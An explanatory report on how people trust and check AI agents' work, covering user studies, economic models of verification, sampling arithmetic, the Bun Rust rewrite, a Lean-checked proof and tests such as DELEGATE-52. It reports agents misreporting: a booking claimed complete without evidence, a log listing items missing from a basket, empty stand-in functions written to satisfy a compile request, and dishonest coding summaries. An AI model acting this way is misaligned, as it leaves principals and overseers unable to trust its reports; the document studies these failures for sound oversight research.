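# Trusting AI agents that act for us, and the difficulty of checking their work

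## What trusting and checking an AI agent mean

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions to reach a goal someone has given it, using tools such as a browser, files or code. The person or organisation it acts for is called its principal. People hand work to agents mostly to save time and attention, so they see little of how the work gets done and have to decide later whether to believe the result. Psychologists and engineers faced a version of this problem decades ago with autopilots, ship navigation and factory control, and much of the vocabulary for AI agents comes from their work.

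### One errand and its hidden errors

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked twelve employees of a large technology company to work out whether annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium would cost a family less than day tickets, and by how much. The family had two adults and two children, aged five and two, and planned four visits in a year. The participants used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and lets its user watch. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. The most common error, made in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the child's price and used an estimate instead. Three of those six users noticed, but none of them found the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price, and only two people noticed. Another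 user saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website, said "I'm just gonna trust it," and continued.

The result of all this is a single number, and a wrong number looks exactly like a right one.

Suppose the family also lets the agent buy whichever option is cheaper. The agent may now choose a reseller, book a day when the aquarium is closed, or add something to the basket that nobody asked for. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, check for such extras separately when they score an agent's work, because a list of the task's requirements will rarely mention an unwanted warranty. Sometimes the facts that should stop a purchase are spread over several pages. *SEAM* (2026) includes a spa booking that is unsafe for the guest, although this isn't stated on any page. In one run the agent stopped and asked the user what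 to do, but an agent can read each page correctly and still make the booking. At the checkout the agent accepts the seller's terms, and as *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out, the only record of the terms shown at that moment is the agent's own.

An agent's final report can also be wrong. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reconstructs a flight booking in which the agent described a reservation page without taking the snapshot it needed to see the page. The agent then created two calendar events with "confirmed" status, which would look the same whether or not a seat had been booked, and reported the booking as complete.

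### Principals, agents and advisers

In the common law of agency, which *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) applies to AI, a "principal" consents to another person, the "agent", acting for them and keeps a right of control. This definition fits software only loosely. *AI Agents are not ready* argues that the law presumes one principal and one agent, whereas an AI agent's behaviour depends on the company that trained the model, the developer who built an application around it and the providers of its tools. The user can neither observe nor change most of what these parties contribute. This report therefore uses "principal" for whoever wants a task done and "agent" for whatever does it, without making any legal claim.

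When one person delegates to another, the principal usually gains the agent's expertise but gives up some control and knows less than the agent about what is going on, as Mateescu describes in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*. People often delegate to AI agents for reasons other than expertise. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) observe in *HANSEL* that people delegate tedious or slow work that they could do perfectly well themselves. The family could do the aquarium sum but would rather not, and checking it thoroughly is almost as much work as doing it again.

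An AI agent differs from a system that only advises because it can act. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent by its tools, which let it run code, call outside services or send messages. An adviser leaves the last step to a person, who can think before taking it. People who use an agent must also judge whether it should have acted at all. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), twenty computer science students used one agent for five everyday tasks. They trusted it least to draft and send an email to a professor (3.10 on a five-point scale), and this was also the action they most wanted to approve first (4.65). Checking which file to submit for a grade carried higher stakes but did not produce the same reaction. The students seem to have minded most about an act that other people would see and nobody could take back, but the study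 had only one email task, so the evidence for this is only suggestive.

The distinction between advising and acting is less clear than the definitions imply. In the aquarium question, the user asks only for advice, but the agent bases that advice on clicks and searches that perhaps nobody saw.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Everyday speech uses "trust" for both a feeling and an act. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that later researchers still build on, separates the two. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of using the agent's work or letting it act. A person's beliefs about the system influence their trust, and trust shapes what they intend to do, but they act on that intention only if circumstances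 allow. An operator may trust a machine but lack the time to switch it on. The participant who saw the unofficial website and carried on relied on the agent despite having doubts, and a questionnaire about trust might have missed that reliance.

An agent's trustworthiness is how capable it really is at the task in hand. Trust is calibrated when it matches that capability. Lee and See call trust that exceeds it overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. *The More You Know* (2019) uses the same standard for automated cars. Overreliance is the behaviour of accepting an agent's work or actions when they are wrong and a reasonable check would have shown it. Someone who accepts a wrong answer that no reasonable check would have exposed has been unlucky, but has not overrelied on the agent. Even a person whose trust is calibrated to an agent that is right nine times in ten will sometimes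 accept a wrong answer.

Trust can be calibrated on average and still be wrong for a particular task. Lee and See therefore add resolution, how finely trust follows differences in capability, and specificity, whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of the whole system. An agent may read prices off a page almost perfectly but guess badly when a price is missing. A user with one overall impression of the agent will trust its guesses too much and its readings too little.

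Lee and See divide the information that trust is based on into three kinds. Performance is what the system does, including its record and reliability. Process is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the person is using it for that. Lee and See note that trust holds up better when it rests on several of these than on only one.

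Performance, process and purpose are all harder to judge with AI agents. A family that has sent its agent on thirty errands has thirty reports, but these are a record of performance only if somebody checked some of them. Users see the process mainly through the agent's own account of its steps, and Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that such accounts may not reflect what the system did. As for purpose, *Human-Agent Interaction & Trust*, an online survey of the field, mentions that a company deploying an agent may want things its user does not, such as extra sales.

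### Four times to check

Verification means any check, by a person or a machine, of whether an agent's output or action is right. An automated system has a human in the loop when a person must approve, watch or review what it does. The phrase covers very different jobs, because a check can come at four times and the checker sees something different at each.

The earliest check comes before the agent starts, when the principal can approve a plan that sets out the intended steps or limits on them. Fortune (2026) describes payment systems in which the agent's provider turns a request into rules that a shop's software can enforce, such as fifteen minutes of searching and no purchase, and shows them to the user for approval. Approving a plan can catch a misunderstanding with little effort, but it cannot catch problems the agent has not yet met. In the aquarium errand, for example, no plan would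 have included guessing the child's price.

A permission prompt is a dialogue in which the agent stops during the run, before a single action, and asks whether to go ahead. In TechRadar's *I tried using ChatGPT Agent to plan a date night*, an agent booking cinema tickets paused at the payment page and then asked once more whether the user wanted the seats. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a prompt should show the exact order, the final price, the people affected and any restrictions, and that "shall I proceed?" may be too compressed. Even a full prompt shows one action and little of what led to it, so the family could approve the correct total for the wrong passes. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, complains more generally that a person can satisfy a demand for approval while understanding nothing about what they are approving. Attention to permission prompts also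 declines as they pile up, which is called approval fatigue.

The principal can also watch the whole run, with the browser in one panel and a commentary in another. This lets them see each page as the agent visits it, including facts that never reach the final answer. But watching continuously takes up the attention that delegation was supposed to free, and someone who only glances occasionally will catch a mistake only by luck. One of the two people who caught the assumption about Washington residents happened to be looking at the right moment.

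The remaining option is to review the finished result, which is what most people have in mind when they delegate. The checker gets an answer and usually a trace, the record of steps, reasons and screenshots that an agent shows its user. Zhang and colleagues describe the shortcomings of several forms of trace. A written summary may include a filter that the agent never applied. A link may open the right page without the search settings the agent used. A full log includes every step, but most of them don't help the checker. Across 96 web tasks, the agents took about twelve steps each, and only about three of those contained anything needed to verify the answer. Checking the answer alone is quicker, but it doesn't separate how well the agent carried out the task from whether the user got what they wanted. Rosset and colleagues score these separately, as process and outcome, because an agent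 can do everything properly and still be stopped by a login page. A review of the finished result also comes too late to undo a purchase that the seller will not refund.

Machines can do the checking at any of these times. An automated check is a test, classifier, proof checker or second AI model that examines an agent's actions or output. Its detection rate is the share of real errors or dangerous actions that it catches. *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting* (Blahunka, 2026) describes a setup for building a phone app in which one AI session acts as manager and approves the other sessions' plans. Two further models review each change before the manager merges it. The human principal can be asleep during all of this, and then has to decide how far to trust the checkers.

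### Complacency and bias

Researchers often use two terms for human failure, and often conflate them. The first, automation complacency, means watching an automated system less closely than its failures warrant, usually after it has worked well for some time. Lee and See describe a standard example, the cruise ship Royal Majesty. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the crew did not intervene while the ship drifted off course for at least a day and ran aground.

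Automation bias is following an automated system's advice, or assuming nothing is wrong when it gives no warning, instead of checking the evidence oneself. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one participant had an agent add food to an online basket. The agent's log listed three items, but the basket held two. The participant read the log attentively and believed it, although the basket was visible in the browser.

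Complacency is about how much someone checks, and bias is about what they base their decisions on. The two overlap when a system raises no alarm. A crew that takes this as proof of a safe course shows both, and it is seldom possible to separate them using an accident record.

### Levels of driving automation

Much of the evidence on how people supervise automation outside the laboratory comes from studies of cars. These studies use a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body, that runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere). At Level 2, partial driving automation, the system steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. At Level 4, the car needs no driver within set limits, such as a particular area of a city. The levels describe who has to watch the road, not how well the system drives.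 A Level 2 system may drive for hours without a mistake, and drivers stop watching the road when it does.

### What agents do at the end of 2026

Software development is the largest use of AI agents, accounting for nearly half of the tool calls that Anthropic sampled from its business customers in early 2026. Customer service, sales, finance and online commerce each accounted for a few per cent. The range of uses is widening. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that the number of people using OpenAI's agent Codex grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth among people who are not software developers.

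Figures for how long agents work alone need care because they measure different things. One is elapsed time. In Anthropic's data, the median stretch of work without a stop lasted about 45 seconds, while the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A single developer can now run agents for longer than that. In November 2026, Blahunka timed one night in which agents built eleven features over 14.6 hours, though the model was working for only 26% of that time and waiting for the rest.

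Another measure is how long the task would have taken a person. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that about a quarter of individual Codex users had handed over at least one task worth more than eight hours of human work. It adds that a model made these estimates from a small sample of users who had agreed to share data. But according to OpenAI's figure in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents finish 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help.

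Agents running side by side can do more hours of work in a day than one person could watch. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026 the heaviest users inside the company regularly ran more than sixty hours of agent work in a day.

### Kinds of evidence

Whether a principal can rely on work they did not see depends on both machines and people, and no single kind of study covers both. Theoretical work can establish what a check would prove and the resources it would need, under stated assumptions, but it can't predict how a tired person will respond after dozens of prompts. Tests on tasks with known answers measure how often agents get the work wrong or misreport it, but they usually don't include the person who reads the agent's report. Tests of automated checks measure how often the checks catch the errors researchers thought to include, which may differ from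 the errors that occur in use.

Experiments include the person who checks the agent's work. The researchers know where the errors are, so they can tell which ones a participant missed. By assigning participants to conditions at random, they can also show whether a display or a warning made a difference. But the sessions are short, and the tasks are not the participants' own. Someone who has come to a laboratory to find mistakes may look harder than they would at home, or may care less because their own money is not at stake.

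Road studies and usage records follow people driving their own cars and doing their own work, sometimes for months. They show what people do but reveal little about why. For example, a log shows that someone clicked "allow", but not whether they read the line above the button. Investigations of crashes and agent failures examine a single case in more detail than any experiment could. But they start from cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how many other people did the same thing without a problem.

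## Why checking is costly and what a check can prove in theory

In May 2026, AI agents translated Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from 535,496 lines of the programming language Zig into another language, Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervised about 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude running at once and finished the work in 11 days. Sumner thinks it would have taken three engineers about a year by hand. (Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025.) At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, far faster than anyone can read code.

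### How long reading takes

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of programs (371 and 246) whose developers had reviewed their own work by a fixed procedure. Developers who read 200 lines an hour or fewer found more than half of the defects in their code. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* covers 2,500 reviews by 50 developers at Cisco, and recommends reading fewer than 300 to 500 lines an hour, in sittings of no more than 60 to 90 minutes. Reviewers who went faster than 1,000 lines an hour were probably not looking at the code. The company that sold Cisco its review software ran this study, and the study counted only the defects that reviewers found, so it can't show what share they missed. Even so, its recommended speed is close to Kemerer and Paulk's.

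At 300 lines an hour, 535,496 lines take about 1,800 hours to read, which is most of a working year. The translation added just over a million lines, which would take about 3,400 hours to read at that rate and about 5,000 at 200 lines an hour. Three engineers work about 6,000 hours in a year. Someone who read all the new code carefully would have saved little time by delegating, and going by Kemerer and Paulk's figures, they might still have missed a large share of the defects.

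Sumner read a lot of the new code next to the old, but mostly relied on other checks. Two other Claude sessions reviewed each change. They saw only the changed lines, not the reasoning of the session that wrote them, and were told to assume the code was wrong. The new program also had to pass Bun's existing test suite, which makes over a million comparisons between what the program does and what it should do. Sumner confirmed by hand that the tests were running and that the agents had not skipped any.

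The rewrite still broke 19 things, all of which the team has since fixed. Most of the faults came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one line both tested a condition and updated a list. Zig runs such a line in every version of a program, but Rust drops it from the version released to users, so the fault never appeared in the developers' own copy. Nineteen faults is a small number for a million lines, but it includes only those that somebody has noticed.

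### A model of when checking pays

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) treats checking as a choice that a rational worker makes by weighing its benefits against its drawbacks. The worker picks two numbers between 0 and 1. The first, d, is the probability of giving a task to an AI instead of doing it by hand, and the second, s, is the effort put into checking the AI's output. If the check exposes an error, the worker redoes the task by hand.

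Let h be the probability that the worker gets the task right by hand, and m the probability that the AI gets it right. The probability that the task ends well is then

(1 − d)h + dm + d(1 − m)φ(s)h

The terms in the sum are the three ways the task can succeed: the worker does it correctly, the AI does it correctly, or the AI makes an error that the worker notices and fixes. The detection function φ(s) is the share of the AI's errors that effort s exposes. It starts at zero and flattens out as effort grows, because the obvious mistakes turn up first.

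Suppose that success is worth b to the worker and failure costs ℓ. Doing the task by hand costs C, and checking costs c(s). The surplus from checking, compared with accepting whatever the AI returns, is

(1 − m) × ((b + ℓ)h − C) × φ(s) − c(s)

The worker incurs c(s) on every task they delegate, but benefits only when the AI was wrong and the check reveals the error. A check is therefore worth less as the AI improves, while c(s) stays the same.

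In their standard example, Huang and colleagues set b at 8, ℓ at 6 and h at 0.75. A worker who puts effort s into checking, measured in the same units as the payoffs, catches a share φ(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs) of the errors, where α is the worker's skill at checking. With α = 1 and the greatest possible effort, the worker catches two-thirds of them. If doing the task by hand takes 2.5 units of effort, catching an error is worth (8 + 6) × 0.75 − 2.5 = 8 to the worker. If the AI is right 65% of the time, 35% of its answers contain an error, and the surplus from checking is 2.8 × φ(s) − s. The first small amount of effort raises φ at a rate of 2α, so it is worth making only if 2.8 × 2α > 1, or α is above about 0.18.

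If the AI is right 95% of the time, the 2.8 falls to 0.4 and the threshold rises to 1.25. Huang and colleagues limit α to between 0 and 1 in this example, so nobody in it would check such an AI.

A worker with α = 1 does best to check the weaker AI with an effort of 0.68, which catches 58% of the AI's errors. The table shows what the same worker would do as the AI improves.

| How often the AI is right | Checking effort (s) | Share of errors caught | Errors accepted per 100 tasks |
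|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.68 | 58% | 14.8 |
| 80% | 0.39 | 44% | 11.2 |
| 90% | 0.13 | 21% | 7.9 |
| 95% | 0 | 0% | 5.0 |

When the AI's errors fall from 35 to 5 in a hundred tasks, a cut of six-sevenths, the errors that the worker accepts fall by only two-thirds. This is because the worker checks less as the AI gets better, and stops checking once it is right about 94% of the time. This happens even if the worker is never bored and knows exactly how accurate the AI is. When the AI is right 95% of the time, such a worker accepts every error.

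Miscalibrated trust leads people to accept many more errors. If this worker believes the AI is right 95% of the time when it is really right 65% of the time, they skip the check and accept 35 errors in a hundred tasks instead of about 15.

### Sudden switches and divided interests

For any given checking effort, the worker's payoff changes linearly with d, the share of work delegated, so the best choice is always to delegate everything or nothing. The worker therefore does everything by hand, delegates everything and checks it, or delegates everything without checking. A small difference in ability can move someone from one of these ways of working to another.

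Suppose a quicker worker, for whom doing the task by hand is a burden of only 1, can use the AI that is right 65% of the time. With a checking skill just below 0.35, this worker does everything by hand. Just above that level, they delegate everything, check it with an effort of 0.75 and catch about 35% of the errors. Their success rate falls slightly, from 75% to 74%, which is odd because they have become better at checking. The extra skill makes delegation attractive to the worker slightly before it improves the results.

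A better AI can lead to worse results. Suppose the share of tasks the AI gets right rises from 65% to 70%, and the quick worker is bad at checking, with an α of 0.1. Before the improvement, they worked by hand and got 75% of tasks right. Now they prefer to delegate without checking, and the success rate drops to 70%.

The worker gains from this and the employer loses. In their example, Huang and colleagues give the employer more to win and lose than the worker, 14 for a success and 12 for a failure, and count only 30% of the worker's effort as a burden on the employer. With the AI that is right 95% of the time, the employer would want a worker with α = 1 to make an effort of 0.75 and catch 60% of the errors. The worker makes no effort, because they bear all of the tedium and only part of the loss. Whether this counts as overreliance depends on whose standard for a reasonable check one uses.

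People who delegate on their own behalf, like the family planning its aquarium visits, don't have this conflict. In the model, having an AI can't make them worse off as long as they know how good it is.

An institution could pay workers to check. Huang and colleagues use a reward of 0.2 per unit of effort as an illustration. With that reward, the skill a worker needs for checking to be worthwhile falls from 0.18 to about 0.14 for the weaker AI. For the AI that is right 95% of the time, it falls only from 1.25 to 1, the top of the skill range. The institution would also have to confirm that workers had checked, and a click on "approve" is poor evidence of that.

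The exact numbers aren't very important, because Huang and colleagues chose values that make the switches easy to see. The switches are sudden partly because they treat all tasks as equally hard. When they let difficulty vary, the boundaries between ways of working blur, but some workers still do worse with an AI than without one.

The model also leaves out false alarms, in which a checker rejects a correct answer. Huang and colleagues had to work around this when they fitted the model to data from one clinician reading chest X-rays. In 38 cases, the clinician agreed with a panel of experts on all 14 possible findings 44.7% of the time when working alone and 39.5% of the time with the AI's help. The AI alone agreed with the panel 36.8% of the time. From these figures, they calculate that the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. But they had first removed the cases in which the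 clinician overruled a correct AI answer, 4.9% of the total, because the model cannot represent them. They meant to show how to fit the model to data, not to test it.

A more serious gap for AI agents is that the model treats all errors as equally harmful and equally easy to find. A slightly wrong total counts the same as a purchase that nobody wanted. The model also covers only one worker and one task, with skills that never change, so it leaves out the possibility that people who stop doing the work by hand can get worse at spotting mistakes in it.

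### What a clean sample shows

Someone who can't check everything can check a random sample and draw conclusions about the rest. If an agent gets 1% of its tasks wrong, the chance that 300 tasks picked at random are all right is 0.99^300, or about 5%. So a person who checks 300 random tasks and finds no errors can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%.

Dividing 3 by the number of clean checks gives a good approximation of the limit in other cases. If the family checked thirty errands and found nothing wrong, they could put the error rate below about 10%. Getting below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean checks, or 500 hours of work at ten minutes each. A single error among the original 300 raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

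These numbers hardly depend on how many tasks the agent does. A company learns about as much from checking 300 random tasks out of a million as from checking 300 out of ten thousand, so random sampling takes by far the least work of any way to learn how reliable an agent is on average. But the tasks must be chosen at random, because people tend to check what is easy to check, and an agent may do better on those tasks.

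The arithmetic also assumes that the checker catches every error. If the checker catches only 58% of them, like the worker in the example above, 300 clean results show only that the true error rate is below about 1.7%.

Sampling is much less useful for catching errors that are rare and severe. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes files in one task out of 10,000. A sample of 300 tasks has about a 3% chance of including one of these errors, and a sample of 3,000 would miss them about three times in four. Showing that the error happens less than once in 10,000 tasks takes about 30,000 checks that find no such error, and even then a company that runs a million tasks could have up to a hundred wrongful deletions. It makes more sense to review every deletion before it happens or to remove the agent's ability to delete things, but both approaches require knowing in advance which actions are dangerous.

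An error rate measured last month, whether from a sample or from a published test of agents, describes last month's model, tools and tasks, which may since have changed. Suppose the first 270 tasks in a sample came from a version of the agent that made no mistakes, and the last 30 from an update that gets one task in twenty wrong. There is about a 21% chance that the principal will find no mistakes in the 300 tasks. They would then conclude that the error rate is below 1% when it is now 5%. They could start a new sample after every update, but providers can change a model without telling users, and a shop can redesign its website overnight.

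### Two checkers with the same blind spots

A natural response to an unreliable check is to add another. If two checkers each catch 80% of errors and their misses are independent, together they miss 20% × 20% = 4%. But if they miss exactly the same errors, the pair still misses 20%. Where a real pair falls in this range can't be worked out from the 80% figure alone, so someone has to measure how often the second checker catches what the first one missed.

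Even a modest overlap in the errors two checkers miss makes them much less effective together. Suppose ten errors in every hundred are invisible to both, perhaps because a web page they both consult is out of date. For each checker to catch 80% of all errors, it must catch about 89% of the other ninety. Together they then miss about 11 errors in a hundred, nearly three times the 4 that independent checkers would miss. A third checker of the same kind would reduce that only to about 10, and adding more could never bring it below 10.

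Huang and colleagues extend their model to several rounds of checking, which they assume are independent. With one common form of the detection function, splitting a fixed amount of effort over several rounds catches exactly the same share of errors as using it all at once. So even in this favourable case, a second round helps only if it adds effort. A checker with a different source of information can find kinds of errors that the first checker would miss even with extra effort. For example, comparing the family's total with the aquarium's own price list is more useful than reading the agent's report a second time.

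In the Bun rewrite, Sumner withheld the writer's reasoning from the reviewing sessions so that it wouldn't persuade them. This removed one shared influence, but the same model still wrote and reviewed the code. The faults in code that looks alike in both languages may well come from a shared blind spot, since a reviewer comparing the old text with the new would see a match. Only experiments can show how much the errors of different AI models overlap in practice.

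### When checking is far cheaper than doing

Some work takes great effort to produce but little to check. A computer can take years to split a large number into its prime factors, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying the factors together. A mathematical proof can also be much easier to check than to produce, if its author writes it in a language that leaves nothing to the reader's judgement. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that in practice a computer does it. Lean is a widely used language for writing such proofs.

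On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude. As Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, it came with a four-page note and no paper, only Lean code. At 300 lines an hour, those 17 million lines would keep one person reading full time for about 28 years. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.)

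The volunteers took some care to avoid shared blind spots. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. They then ran the proof through Lean's own checker and several others, written by different people in different programming languages. Two of these come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, given the usual axioms of set theory. The volunteers ran the checkers on an inert copy, in case the original files contained code that could interfere with the checking. A Lean proof can also rest on extra assumptions added by its author, so Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed every assumption the main theorems depend on and found only Lean's three standard axioms.

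A computer can confirm that a proof establishes a particular Lean statement, but people have to decide whether that statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. In this case, they had done so in advance. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published a formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* sixteen months before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have shaped it to fit one. Experts in Lean and in number theory had examined it, and two separate programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. People therefore had to judge only that statement and the definitions behind it, and could leave checking the 17 million lines to machines.

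Skipping this step can mislead people even when every line of the code is valid. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, says around 45% of them came with Lean code. TheHigherGeometer (2026), on Mastodon, quotes the blog's finding that in about 38 of 290 cases the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main results, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" next to the paper could easily have assumed that it did.

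A proof can also be checked without anybody understanding it. Two days after the release, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft explaining the argument in ordinary mathematical terms, but it still relied on thirteen statements it did not prove. Mathematicians knew that the hypothesis was true before they could follow why. That is enough for someone who wants only a correct result, and it is much more than most people who delegate work can get.

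Most people who use agents have no exact statement of what they want. To get a comparable guarantee for the aquarium errand, the family would first have to define which prices count, what happens if a price is missing and whether a discount for Washington residents applies. By then they would have done much of the errand themselves. The answer would also depend on facts that a proof checker can't look up. It could confirm that the total follows from the prices, but not that the aquarium charges those prices.

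The Bun project was closer to the mathematical case, because the old program was a detailed account of what the new one should do. The same tests could check both versions, since they were written in a language that didn't depend on Zig or Rust. But each test covers one situation, whereas a proof covers every situation its statement describes. A loosely worded goal also caused trouble. When Sumner asked for every part of the program to compile (translate into a form the computer could run), the agents replaced some functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins, which met the request as worded but did none of the work. Sumner noticed and changed the reviewers' instructions so that they would reject such workarounds. Few people who give an agent a task have an older, correct version to compare its work with, let alone Bun's 60,000 or so tests.

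### Goods that buyers cannot judge

Economists use the term "credence goods" for goods and services whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them. Car repairs are a common example. The car runs, but the owner doesn't know whether it needed the new part. By contrast, one bad meal is usually enough to judge a restaurant. The seller of a credence good often decides what the customer needs and then supplies it, which makes it easy to sell too much or do the job badly. Customers protect themselves by relying on guarantees, second opinions and the seller's reputation, though a reputation is little help if earlier customers couldn't judge the work either.

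Much of what agents produce is hard to judge even after it has been used. Some errors show up in use, as when a program crashes or a booking turns out not to exist, but others go unnoticed. A family that buys annual passes on an agent's advice can visit the aquarium four times, enjoy every visit and never find out that day tickets would have cost less.

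## Tests of AI agents' work and of their reports on it

How hard it is to catch a fault in an agent's work depends on what the reviewer needs to know. A careful reviewer will find errors that are visible in the work itself, such as a column of prices that doesn't add up, a link to a page that doesn't exist, or a program that crashes on opening.

Catching other errors requires outside knowledge. In the aquarium errand, the family could have caught the guessed price for a child only by looking up the real one. Someone reviewing a summary of a patient's records may need the records, medical training or both.

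Work can also be correct but not what the principal wanted. An agent asked to book the cheapest flight may choose one with a nine-hour layover that the traveller would have paid a lot to avoid. Checking the facts won't reveal this problem. The reviewer has to know what the traveller would have accepted, and the traveller may not have thought about it before seeing the ticket.

### Documents after twenty edits

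Testers usually need an expert to write the correct answer to each task before they can count an agent's errors. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), a study from Microsoft Research, avoids this with a test called DELEGATE-52. It covers documents from 52 professional fields, including program code, crystallography and music notation. The researchers pair each edit with another that reverses it. For example, a model might split a list of expenses into one file per category and then merge the files again. If both steps go well, the content matches the original. A program written for each kind of document compares the two versions, so a change of layout doesn't count as damage.

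The main test consists of ten of these round trips in a row, or twenty edits, with no corrections along the way. The model also receives some irrelevant files, as it might in a real work folder. Of the 19 models tested, the three strongest (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) had damaged 25% of the content on average by the twentieth edit. The table gives the percentage of content that four OpenAI models preserved.

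| Model | After 2 edits | After 20 edits | After 20 edits, with tools | After 20 edits, no irrelevant files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 77.8 |
| GPT 5.2 | 92.7 | 66.1 | 63.4 | 74.5 |
| GPT 5.1 | 90.8 | 60.5 | 52.1 | 67.0 |
| GPT 4.1 | 88.9 | 49.5 | 40.4 | 52.3 |

All four models did worse with tools, by about three to nine points, even though a model that can run code could move text around without retyping it. Damage was also greater in longer documents. GPT 5.4 preserved 91.4% of documents of about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), but only 59.9% of documents ten times as long.

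Although the average scores declined gradually, most round trips returned the document almost intact and a few ruined a large part of it. Round trips that lowered the score by at least ten points accounted for about 80% of all the damage. With GPT 5.4, 13.9% of runs had a failure this severe within two edits, and 55.2% had one within twenty.

This makes spot checks weak. If a run contains one severe failure, a reviewer who compares the document before and after one randomly chosen round trip will miss it nine times in ten. Comparing the last version with the first would expose the failure, but only because the two should be identical in this test. In ordinary work the final document should differ from the original, so the reviewer has to separate the changes they asked for from the ones they didn't.

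The kind of damage also changed as models improved, with weaker models mostly losing content and the strongest mostly altering it. A reader can see that a recipe is short if it has lost three ingredients, but would need the original or some knowledge of cooking to notice the wrong quantity of salt.

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* responds to discussion of the research. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test that doesn't measure whether a model completed its task or satisfied the user. A model that ignored every request and returned the document untouched would get a perfect score, and the original paper warns that a model trained on the test might learn to do that. *Further Notes* also describes the researchers' tools as a simplified set-up. It says that commercial products can reduce the damage with repeated checks and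 software built for particular kinds of document, but gives no figures for how much this helps.

The damage also varied widely by field, averaging less than 1% in Python code. A programmer who has been happy delegating code for months therefore has little reason to expect an agent to handle a recipe or a bus timetable as reliably.

Models improved quickly on DELEGATE-52 before the study came out in April 2026. GPT-4o, from November 2024, preserved 14.7% of the content, while GPT 5.4, from sixteen months later, preserved 71.5%. Today's best models probably do better than the 25% figure implies, but there seem to be no published scores for models released since the study.

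### Newer models at office work and programming

Other tests include newer models, but they measure success at a task, not damage to a document. Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* includes 101 tasks in which an agent builds a financial model in a spreadsheet. GPT-6 Astra passed 16 of them (15.8%) and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 8 (7.9%). On a different spreadsheet test, reported in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, those two models each scored about 23%, and Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, with 38.3%. Snorkel AI and Surge AI both sell data for training AI models, so they have a financial interest in tests that current models fail.

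Epoch AI, a research group, tested six AI models on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard the group expects of an employee. The six included the two models in the title, which lead the group's general ranking of AI models.

An agent can score low on hard tasks and still be trustworthy. The principal loses some time when an agent admits that it failed, but may act on the result if the agent reports success instead.

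### Whether agents describe their work truthfully

When AI developers release a major model, they publish a system card, a long document on how they tested the model. Digital Applied (2026), a technology agency, highlights a result from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. In a test of how honestly models summarise coding work, 4.6% of Fable 5's summaries were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6.

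That is a fourteenfold improvement within a few months. But if the rate in ordinary work were also 4.6%, someone who read thirty summaries would have about a 76% chance of encountering at least one that was dishonest. The actual rate may well be lower, since testers often choose situations where a model is more likely to mislead.

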